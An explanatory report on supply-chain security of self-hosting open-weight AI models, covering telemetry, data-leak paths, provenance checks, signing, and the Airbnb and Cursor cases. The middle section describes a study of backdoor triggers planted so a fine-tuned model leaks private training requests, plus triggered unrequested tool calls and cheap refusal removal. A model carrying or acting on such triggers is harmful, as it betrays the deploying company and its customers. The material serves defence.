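# Supply-chain security of running third-party open-weight AI models in a company's own data centre

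## What a company takes in when it runs an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that has the weights can self-host the model, which means running it on servers the company controls without sending requests to the developer, the organisation that trained it.

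Supply-chain security covers where an organisation's third-party components came from, whether anyone altered them on the way, and what they can do once inside. Companies have long checked software for these things, but the usual methods work badly for a model, because most of it is numbers that nobody can read line by line, and because the account that uploaded it may belong to a stranger who reworked someone else's release.

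Companies mostly download their models from public sites called model hubs. The main one is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. The chipmaker Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for it in September 2026, as Gillin (2026) reported in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

### What is in the download

Take Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. The "27B" gives its size, 27 billion weights. To make a model of this kind, a developer runs text through a network whose weights start out random, measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. Shorter rounds of training on sample conversations and graded answers then turn the text predictor into an assistant. The developer saves the final weights and uploads them to a hub, in a folder with the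 other things someone needs to run them. Contents vary, but a company should expect most of these:

- The weights, split over several large files. At two bytes per weight, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. The largest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, and would fill about 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. The file format matters for security: safetensors stores plain data, while the older pickle format can run code when someone opens the file.
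- A tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), swaps each for a number, and turns the model's output back into text.
- Configuration files. These are short and list the type of network, how many layers it has and how wide they are. The server builds an empty network from them and then pours in the weights.
- A chat template, a small script that joins the company's standing instructions, the user's message and any earlier turns into the single string of text that the model receives. It runs on every request, so anyone who edits it can change what the model reads without touching a weight.
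- Python code, sometimes. If the network's design is too new for the common loading libraries, the developer supplies the code that defines it, and the company has to decide whether to let that code run.

The folder does not include the inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. The company gets this separately, often from an open-source project such as vLLM, along with the many libraries it depends on. When an employee asks a question, the server fills in the chat template, the tokenizer converts the result to numbers, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, and these last two steps repeat until the answer is complete. The weights are only used in arithmetic and cannot open a file or a network connection, but the software around them can.

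According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the US National Security Agency and its partners list six parts of an AI supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. A self-hosting company can inspect, or at least choose, nearly all of these, but the training data usually stays with the developer.

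### Why this is less than open source

Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can read how a program works and build it again. Someone who has only a model's weights can change the model by training it further, but cannot read how it works or rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient. It notes that many people in the field would reserve the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and training code, and that few developers publish those.

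Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable releases with the definition of open-source AI kept by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long decided which software licences count as open source. None of the sixteen came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. Outside those sixteen, the American research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes training data along with its weights, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

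The label matters less here than the missing data. A deploying company cannot search the training set for planted examples, and it cannot repeat the training to see whether the same behaviour comes out. (For a large model it could hardly afford to anyway.)

### Copies of copies

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on a smaller set of data, such as a company's own support tickets. Another common change is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the 54 gigabytes above shrink to about 13.5, so the model fits on cheaper hardware but loses some accuracy. People also merge two models by combining their weights. All three methods produce derivative models, which many people upload.

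Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone, growing by 180 to 210 a day. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the total above 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that growth rate. Alibaba's own figure was already above 300,000 in August, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The gap may be due to different definitions. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) identifies derivatives by a tag on the hub that names the parent model, a method that misses untagged copies.

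A company that deploys an open-weight model therefore often gets the file from someone other than the developer. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other people's models. The name on a release also doesn't reliably show which country its weights came from. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters, or weights, in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻, which cites the same report. Some of those adaptations only converted the format or tuned the model for particular chips. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee express concern about companies that adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

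### Who makes them

China has more strong open-weight developers than any other country. The ones a company will encounter most often are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM), followed by MiniMax, Xiaomi, Tencent and Baidu.

American developers that built their own very large open models in 2026 include Nvidia (Nemotron 3), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling) and Arcee AI (Trinity-Large). OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Microsoft (Phi), IBM (Granite) and Ai2 (Olmo) also have open model families. The main European developer is the French company Mistral.

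Which open-weight models lead depends on the measure. Qwen dominates downloads, with 942 million by March 2026 in Lambert and Brand's count, but small models drive that total. About three-quarters of all the downloads they tracked were of models under 10 billion parameters. In the business traffic figures published by Databricks, a data-platform company, the only open-weight developers listed separately are Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, not Qwen.

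### Three ways to use the same model

A company that wants to use a DeepSeek model, for example, can host it itself, sign up for DeepSeek's own online service, or pay a cloud host that has downloaded the weights and serves the model to many customers. Baseten, Fireworks, Together AI and the big cloud providers offer this kind of hosting. The model may be the same in all three cases, but different parties hold the data.

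| | Developer's online service | Third-party cloud host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts | The developer | The host | The deploying company |
| Who holds the weights in use | The developer | The host | The deploying company |
| Who holds the server's logs | The developer | The host | The deploying company |
| Who can switch the version | The developer | The host | The deploying company |

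In the first two columns, the contract sets how long the other party keeps prompts and whether it may train on them. Some companies also use a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to dozens of providers, so one more business handles the prompt. A company that runs its own inference server on rented cloud machines is closer to self-hosting because it controls the server and the logs, although the cloud provider owns the hardware.

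People often overlook these differences in public debate. The concern that prompts will reach servers in China applies only to a developer's online service. Running the same developer's weights on a bank's own machines raises different concerns.

### Why companies choose them, and how many do

Price is the first attraction of open-weight models. 凤凰网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 in one test of web-page design, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for the Anthropic model. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models of similar performance. This lag matters little for much office work, which does not need the best model available. The list prices are for hosted use, however, and a company that hosts the model itself pays for hardware and staff instead.

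Companies also run open-weight models for customisation and control. A company can fine-tune the weights on its own data, keep its prompts in its own data centre, and use the same version for as long as it likes. It also avoids price changes by the model's provider. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 in August 2026, which did not affect anyone running their own copy.

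Adoption has clearly grown fast in 2026. How far it has got is harder to say, because each published figure counts something different:

- Databricks measures tokens that customers send through its gateway to models it hosts. The open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. The data come from more than 10,000 organisations, per Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).
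- Vercel, a web-hosting company, counts tokens through its own gateway. There the open-weight share went from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, Gillin writes. It made up only 14% of estimated spending, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) pointed out in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.
- Menlo Ventures, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, puts open models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models.
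- A developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found 79% using open models and 71% using closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.
- Lambert and Brand count requests to Hugging Face's file servers for about 1,500 language models. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million.

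Downloads are the weakest guide to business use. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, and every download counts. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one to the total. Totals from different sources also disagree. Alibaba claims 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million in February 2026, or about 0.9 billion over six months at that rate. Both figures could be correct, because Lambert and Brand's count leaves out image models, embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search) and downloads from every other hub, and Qwen was growing quickly.

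None of this shows how many companies self-host. The gateway figures describe models on someone else's servers, and a model running in a company's own data centre doesn't send usage data to anyone. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise", and self-hosting has hardly been measured at all.

### Four questions that people run together

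Asking whether an open-weight model is "safe" to run means asking four questions, which have different answers and need different evidence. People often mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all four.

1. Does data leave the company? This depends on where the model runs and what its server can reach. Self-hosting takes the developer out of the path of the prompts. It does not stop supporting software from sending usage statistics, or an agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act) from posting a document to an outside address.
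2. Are the files genuine? They may be exactly what the developer published, or a copy that someone altered. Digital fingerprints and signatures can settle this where the developer provides them.
3. Can the files or the software run hostile code? The places to look are pickle files, the optional Python code, the chat template and the inference server. This is fairly ordinary software security.
4. Is the trained behaviour trustworthy? A developer, or anyone who fine-tuned the model later, could have trained in a hidden trigger, an input that switches on behaviour absent the rest of the time. A model can also do damage with no malice behind it, by writing insecure code for instance. Testers can try many inputs but never all of them.

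A company can do well on the first three and still have a problem with the fourth. A model with genuine weights, stored in a safe file format and run on a server with no internet connection, can still generate code with a security hole, which an employee can then copy into the company's payment system.

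## What the developer can and cannot see after release

Publishing a model's weights gives the developer no connection to the companies that download them. The software around the model can still send information out of a self-hosting company, but much of it goes to someone other than the developer.

### Why weights cannot send anything

An inference server uses the weights only for arithmetic, multiplying numbers by them to choose each token. It then returns the finished text to the program that sent the request.

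To send something over a network, a program has to ask the operating system to open a connection. Nothing in the calculation above makes such a request, whatever values the weights have, so the same is true of a model whose developer meant harm. (This assumes a plain-data format such as safetensors rather than pickle.)

The weights determine the text a model writes, so a model could write a web address with a customer's name in it. The address would do nothing until another program acted on it. But a chat window that automatically loads images will request any image whose address appears in an answer, and that request sends the whole address, including the name, to the server's owner. The company can prevent this by setting the chat window not to load outside images.

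A company that wants to know where its data could go has to list the software that can open a network connection and find out what data each program sends and who receives it.

### The download leaves a record

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers and collects nothing extra from the user to do so, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes two levels of access to download data for developers. An organisation on a paid plan sees daily download totals for each model it has published. For a further fee, it can get a log that lists the time, model, country, region or city, and requesting software for each request. The log replaces the user's name or network address with a hash, a scrambled code that nobody can turn back into the original. A developer could therefore see that one unnamed account in Frankfurt had downloaded a model ten times, but not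 which company the account belonged to.

A developer can see who has asked to download a model if the model is "gated", which means that users have to request access first. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address with the developer, who can add further questions to the form. The developer can then download a list of everyone who asked from Hugging Face, and any work email addresses on it can be used to identify the users' companies.

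The hub's operator can see more than the developer, because requests reach its servers with the account and network address attached. Sometimes the operator and the developer are the same business. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and now owns Hugging Face, and Alibaba publishes Qwen and runs ModelScope, a large Chinese hub. Hashing the names in a developer's log protects a company less if the developer's parent owns the original records.

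According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the company's standard download library contacts the hub to check for a newer version even when the model file is already on disk. If the user has logged in, it also sends their access token by default. The hub can therefore detect every restart of a server that loads its model by its hub name. The logs sold to developers include requests that fetch no file, so these checks may well appear there too.

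The company can close this path by downloading the model once on a separate machine and copying it to internal storage, where the server loads it. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on the server stops the library from contacting the hub, but the original download stays on record.

### Usage statistics from the serving software

The inference server vLLM sends usage statistics by default. The project's engineers use them to see which hardware and settings are common, according to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*. The statistics cover the cloud provider, the processors and memory, the number and type of graphics chips, the vLLM version and the model's architecture (the type of network). The architecture name often identifies the model family, such as Qwen or Llama, but not which release the company runs or what it used for fine-tuning.

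vLLM's published source code shows that the server generates a random identifier and sends a full message when it starts, then sends a shorter one every ten minutes while it runs. The messages include some settings, such as whether vLLM uses ModelScope as its hub, but have no field for prompts or answers.

The vLLM server sends all its usage data to the vLLM project, which publishes part of it in aggregate. The model's developer receives nothing directly. A company can check what it is sending because the server writes the same messages to a local file, `usage_stats.json`. Setting `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` turns the messages off. If a firewall blocks them instead, the server keeps running.

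Hugging Face's libraries also collect usage data by default, each under its own policy. The fine-tuning library TRL sends one message each time someone starts a training run. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the message contains the training method, the type of model, the rough number of processors and the chip. It leaves out dataset names, file paths and the model's name, but as with any web request, the receiving server still gets the sender's network address. Hugging Face's inference server, Text Generation Inference, reports details of the machine and, unless the operator turns this off, sends Hugging Face a trace of the running code when an error occurs.

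`HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` stops Hugging Face's Python libraries from sending usage statistics. `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` does the same for both those libraries and vLLM. It does not stop the check for newer versions; only the offline setting does that. This difference is easy to miss. The sample command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, for example, turns off vLLM's statistics but leaves the connection to the hub on.

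These statistics matter little to most companies, but a defence contractor might not want outsiders to know how many chips it has and which model family runs on them.

### Paths that can carry prompts and documents

Download records and usage statistics contain no customer data. Five other paths can.

- Python code that comes with a model runs with the server's permissions. It can read the prompts and send them to any address its author chose, if the network allows it. The company can refuse to run such code, or have someone review it and then run it on a machine with no route to the internet.
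- An agent's tools act on the text the model writes. When the model asks for a web search, the search company receives the query. When it opens a page, the site's owner receives the full address, and an email tool can reach anyone. A developer could even train a model to make tool calls that nobody asked for when a hidden trigger appears. The company can limit which tools the agent has and which addresses they can contact.
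- Fallback settings can send requests to an online service. Companies often put gateway software in front of their models, and it may have a second choice for when the local server is full or down. If that second choice is an online copy of the same model, the developer or cloud host running it receives the entire prompt, attached documents included. Employees are unlikely to notice, because the answers look the same. Deleting the online service's access keys from the gateway closes this path.
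- Bug reports can contain real prompts. An engineer whose model produces nonsense may paste the prompt and the server's log into the developer's public issue page, where anyone can read them. The company can require staff to reproduce the fault with invented text first.
- Derivative models carry traces of the data used to make them. A company that publishes its fine-tuned weights gives everyone, including the original developer, a copy to examine. A company that only offers the model inside a product still lets outsiders query it. It can keep private data out of the training set, or keep the derivative for internal use.

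A company cannot count on hiding which model it built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### Recovering a company's fine-tuning data

A developer who can query a model derived from its own might learn much more than where that model came from. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a malicious developer could prepare a model before release so that it would later reproduce the private data of whoever fine-tuned it.

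The researchers acted as both the developer and the deploying company. As the developer, they trained a hidden trigger into four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. As the company, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 pairs of user requests and answers. They ran the experiment with two datasets, one of general instructions and one that added questions about finance. Over 99% of the requests were new to the model. Finally, as the developer again, they queried the fine-tuned model and compared its output with the 5,000 original examples. For this step they could only send text and read the replies, as an ordinary user can.

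With no advance knowledge of the data, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the requests word for word. With partial knowledge of how the requests were worded, they recovered up to 94.9%, for the largest model. Some of this leakage happens without the trigger. In one comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they recovered 9.1% of the requests from a version without the trigger and 39.6% from the version with it.

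The method recovers the requests but not the answers. If a company trained on support tickets, this still exposes what its customers wrote. Zhang and colleagues also point out that someone who has the requests can get new answers from any strong model.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the tampering. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.3 both with and without the trigger. The researchers then tried several defences:

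- Asking the model in plain language to repeat its training data did raise suspicion when the trigger was an ordinary sentence. When the trigger was a nonsense phrase, the results looked much like those of a clean model.
- Fine-tuning for longer, in the hope of overwriting the trigger, could make the leak worse.
- Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example leaves a strong mark, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

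The attack depends on the company training the model to predict the requests as well as the answers. Several fine-tuning libraries, including TRL, did this by default at the time, but a company can choose to train on the answers alone, which should remove most of what the attack relies on. The developer also needs to query the finished model many times. Even the smallest version of the realistic test allowed for up to 100,000 replies. That many replies to one account would be easy to notice, but spread over many accounts and several months, they might pass for normal traffic on a busy public chatbot.

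In this laboratory demonstration, the researchers planted the trigger themselves and did not search for one in released models. The method worked on American and Chinese models, so the concern applies to any developer and to anyone who uploads a modified copy.

### One assistant on two networks

Much depends on the network. For example, a retailer might fine-tune an open-weight model on old support tickets so that its support staff can use it to draft replies. At first the server is on an isolated network with no route to the internet. Later the retailer gives the server web access so that the model can look up delivery delays.

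| Path | Isolated network | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| Hub records | One download, made from another machine | Also a check at each restart, unless the server is in offline mode |
| Usage statistics | The software tries to send them and fails | They reach vLLM and Hugging Face unless someone turns them off |
| Code shipped with the model | Can read prompts but cannot send them out | Can send prompts to any address the network allows |
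| Agent tools | Reach internal systems only, such as the order database | The search company sees queries and site owners see requested addresses. Either may contain customer details |
| Fallback to an online service | Cannot connect | The service receives whole prompts, if the gateway has a key for it |
| Bug reports | Staff can still copy text out by hand | The same |
| Recovery of fine-tuning data | The developer cannot query the model | The developer still has no account, but a web page could carry its text to the model and a web request could carry the reply back |

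Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination of two techniques in the last row. It matters because anyone who can get a web page in front of an assistant that reads them can supply part of its input, even if only employees use the assistant. A company might assume that outsiders cannot reach such a tool.

The retailer can keep most of the isolated network's protection by not connecting the inference server to the internet. A separate program can instead fetch pages from a short list of approved sites, such as those of the delivery firms, and pass the text to the server. Shipped code then can't connect directly to the internet, and the server can't send out usage statistics directly. The program also has to check the addresses it requests, because they can still contain customer details.

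### What the developer keeps and what it loses

After release, the developer still has an identical copy of the model. It can run that copy as often as it likes on its own machines, looking for inputs that produce faulty code or reveal confidential instructions, without sending any requests to the deploying company. Any weakness it finds exists in every unmodified copy. Anyone else who has downloaded the weights can do the same, but the developer also knows what went into the training.

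Fine-tuning the company's copy may remove some of the original model's weaknesses, but the company should not rely on this. A trigger that Zhang and colleagues planted survived fine-tuning, compression and further safety training.

In exchange, the developer gives up nearly all control over the copies:

- It cannot patch them. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps running until someone at the company replaces it.
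- It cannot recall them. The developer can delete the model from the hub, and the files already on a company's disks will stay there.
- It cannot monitor them. An online service can watch for abuse and suspend accounts, while the developer of a self-hosted model doesn't know what people ask it.
- It cannot switch them off, whether over a commercial dispute or because a government orders it to.

The developer also can't stop anyone from changing the model's behaviour. The House committees' report of November 2026 gives an example from Zhipu's newest open-weight model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), further work costing an estimated $4,400 cut the share of requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

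If the terms for newer versions change, as IANS notes, the deploying company can keep using the version it has. But it has to maintain that version itself, and it may learn of a flaw only if someone on its staff follows the developer's announcements.

A careless setup can let the developer change what the company runs. If a server loads the latest version of a model by its hub name, the library will download whatever the developer, or someone who has taken over its account, has uploaded since the last restart. The company can prevent this by specifying an exact version or loading the model from an internal copy.

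### The Airbnb dispute

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the home-rental company used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". In a letter of April 29, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) asked Chesky to explain. The committees warned of censorship, weak safety, and exposure of data to companies that Chinese law obliges to assist state intelligence work.

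The committees' data warning concerned a company that reaches a model through a remote connection "rather than deploying it within infrastructure it controls", and they asked Airbnb which arrangement it used for each model. The public argument that followed lost this distinction. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House China Select Committee, 2026) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, as saying that the models introduce "hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk". *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) describes the worry as one about sharing data with AI companies in China. The committees also blurred the distinction in one part of their letter, where they asked how much customer data Airbnb had "transmitted to or processed by" Chinese models, as if the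 two were the same.

Chesky replied in May, "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies," according to Lung in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*. He added that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and that "an open-source model does not have access to data".

The committees' November report largely supports the first statement. Airbnb told investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and had no contract with a Chinese developer. According to IANS, the committees accepted that US hosting makes it much less likely that user data goes directly to China. Bot Mutiny reported that a US service provider owns the servers, so Airbnb is not self-hosting in the strict sense.

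Chesky's statement that the model has no access to data is wrong as worded. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The models process all of that text. Chesky presumably meant that Alibaba does not receive it, which is true. The difference would matter if the assistant had web access or if Airbnb had trained it on customers' messages.

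The answers differ for each way of using a Chinese developer's model:

| Claim | Self-hosting | US cloud host | Developer's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach a company subject to Chinese law (the letter's warning) | No, if the company has closed the side paths | No, if no business handling the prompts is subject to that law | Yes |
| No data goes to Chinese companies (Chesky) | True on the same condition | True on the same condition, though the US host receives the prompts | False |
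| The model has no access to data (Chesky) | False | False | False |
| Hidden vulnerabilities put data at risk (Moolenaar) | Possible, mainly through tools, shipped code or fine-tuning data | Possible in the same ways | Possible, and the developer has the prompts anyway |

On the evidence published so far, Chesky was right about where Airbnb's data goes, and the letter's warning about remote access did not apply to Airbnb's setup. Moolenaar's broader claim is harder to settle. The letter includes a question about whether anyone had audited the weights for "hidden data exfiltration mechanisms". Weights stored as plain data cannot send data out on their own, but they can contain trained behaviour that misuses a tool, and the server's location does not rule that out.

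## Checking where the files came from and whether they were changed

Software that downloads a model usually asks for it by a two-part name: the account that published it, then the model. The name says where to look on the hub, but the files there today may differ from the ones the developer released. This can happen in several ways:

- A lookalike account. Someone registers a name close or identical to a well-known organisation's and uploads an altered model. Protect AI, in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, described such accounts on Hugging Face in 2024. Attackers had already used the same trick on the public sites for Python and JavaScript packages.
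- A reused account name. A publisher deletes its account, and a stranger registers the name.
- A compromised account. An attacker who steals a developer's password or access token can upload files under the real name, on the real page.
- An altered copy. Someone who converts or compresses a model can change its behaviour at the same time. This is hard to spot because an honest compressed copy also differs from the original in nearly every byte.

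### The 2025 research on reused names

On September 3, 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

They explain the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model for reading dental images. A larger firm buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes DentalAI's account. Hugging Face forwards requests for the old name to the new address, so clinics' software keeps working. Then a stranger registers "DentalAI" and uploads a different model under the old name. The forwarding stops, and every program that still uses the old name receives the stranger's file, with no error message. If DentalAI had deleted its account without moving the model, downloads would have failed and the clinics would at least have noticed.

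The researchers then tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing hostile code. When the service deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, and several affected models in the catalogue of Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site. A company could therefore receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

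Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned for abandoned models every day and blocked the deployment of any it finds. The researchers said the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. They removed their hostile code afterwards and did not report any criminals using the method.

### Four checks

1. Pin an exact version. Hugging Face gives every version of a model a commit ID, a long code computed from its contents and history. If the company's software asks for that ID, later uploads have no effect. A stranger who takes over the name cannot in practice produce different files with the same ID, so the download fails instead of fetching the wrong model. A label such as "main" gives no such protection, because the account's owner can move it to newer files.
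2. Compare a cryptographic hash. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. It matters where the expected code comes from. An attacker who controls the account can replace both the file and the code shown beside it, so a match there only shows that the download arrived intact. A code from the developer's own website, or one that the company recorded earlier, is better evidence.
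3. Verify the developer's signature, if there is one.
4. Store an approved copy internally. The company scans the whole folder, including the tokenizer and chat template, copies it to its own storage, and has its servers load only from there. It should check the hashes again at loading, since someone inside the company could alter the files too.

Saraf and Balassiano also recommend searching the company's code for model names, which can turn up in default settings, comments and example notebooks.

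If a third party compressed the model, these checks confirm only that the company has that party's file, not that it behaves like the original. It is safer to download the developer's own release, verify it, and compress it in-house.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a standard method for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who then worked at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

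The signing tool computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest listing the file paths and hashes, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, which only the developer should hold, and the signature is stored in a small separate file alongside the model. The deploying company's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature. Because the manifest covers the whole folder, the check fails if either the chat template or the weights have been edited.

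Developers can sign model files with their own keys or certificates, or with the Sigstore service, according to OpenSSF. With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. The company checks that the certificate names the account it expected.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed these exact files, and that nobody has changed them since. An attacker who steals a developer's hub password, but not its means of signing, cannot sign as the developer. The company still has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because the owner of a lookalike account can also produce a valid signature for an altered model.

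A signature cannot prove that a developer trained a model honestly. If the developer trains a hidden trigger into the model and then signs it, the signature is still valid. The signature also does not show how the developer made the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists signed records of a model's origin as something the OpenSSF software aims to support later.

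Nvidia, the clearest adopter of signing, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also lists Kaggle as having integrated signing, but describes the work as a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. With automatic signing, an attacker using a stolen account would presumably get a valid signature too. There seems to be no published count of how many releases carry signatures in 2026. A company should expect some models to be unsigned, and rely on pinning and hashes for those.

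### How a model's origin gets lost

A signature identifies whoever signed the latest version. With a derivative model, the company also needs to know which model it was derived from, and on a hub the uploader supplies this information. An uploader can describe a modified copy as trained from scratch, as the networking company Cisco points out in *Model Provenance Kit*. Companies also lose track of their own models when they fine-tune them without recording the changes. After someone has merged, compressed and renamed a model, its page may no longer mention the original.

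A model's brand can give the wrong impression of its origin even when the publisher discloses the parent model. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined 46 of Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to the models' documentation, 27 started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama weights and ten from Nvidia's own.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor. In the announcement, Anysphere called the model "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not say that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

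VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer who posts as Fynn worked this out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request and found the model's internal name, which contained `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

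Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the connection within hours and said that about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot responded warmly and said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

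Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor chose it after testing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge, and how efficiently they ran. It then trained the model further, mostly on code, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, used the same base. In November, after the House committees published their report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might drop Chinese models.

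Fynn identified the base model from a label, without having to analyse the model itself. If Anysphere had changed the label, outsiders would have had to wait for the company to disclose the base model or try to infer it from the model's answers. In the meantime, a customer whose rules excluded Chinese models would have been breaking them unknowingly.

### Testing for parentage

A company that has a model's weights can compare them with those of possible parent models. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays measurably close to its parent.

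Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool released in April 2026, uses this difference. It compares the models' configuration files and, if those are inconclusive, takes five measurements from the weights. One is the correlation between matching layers, which is close to zero for separately trained models. Another compares how the models arrange their tokens relative to one another, a pattern that survives fine-tuning. The kit leaves tokenizer similarity out of the score because unrelated models often share a tokenizer.

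Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised derivative, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. All four errors involved drastic rebuilding, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to four or replacing its vocabulary. This is a good result, but the test was small and run by the tool's maker, and it is weaker evidence that the kit would detect a deliberately disguised model. The kit's initial database also covered only about 150 base models, so a search can miss a parent that isn't among them.

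*AWM*, a paper on another way of comparing weights, points out that long further training also makes identification harder. Composer 2 had a great deal of further training. Outsiders could not have compared its weights anyway, because they could reach the model only through Cursor.

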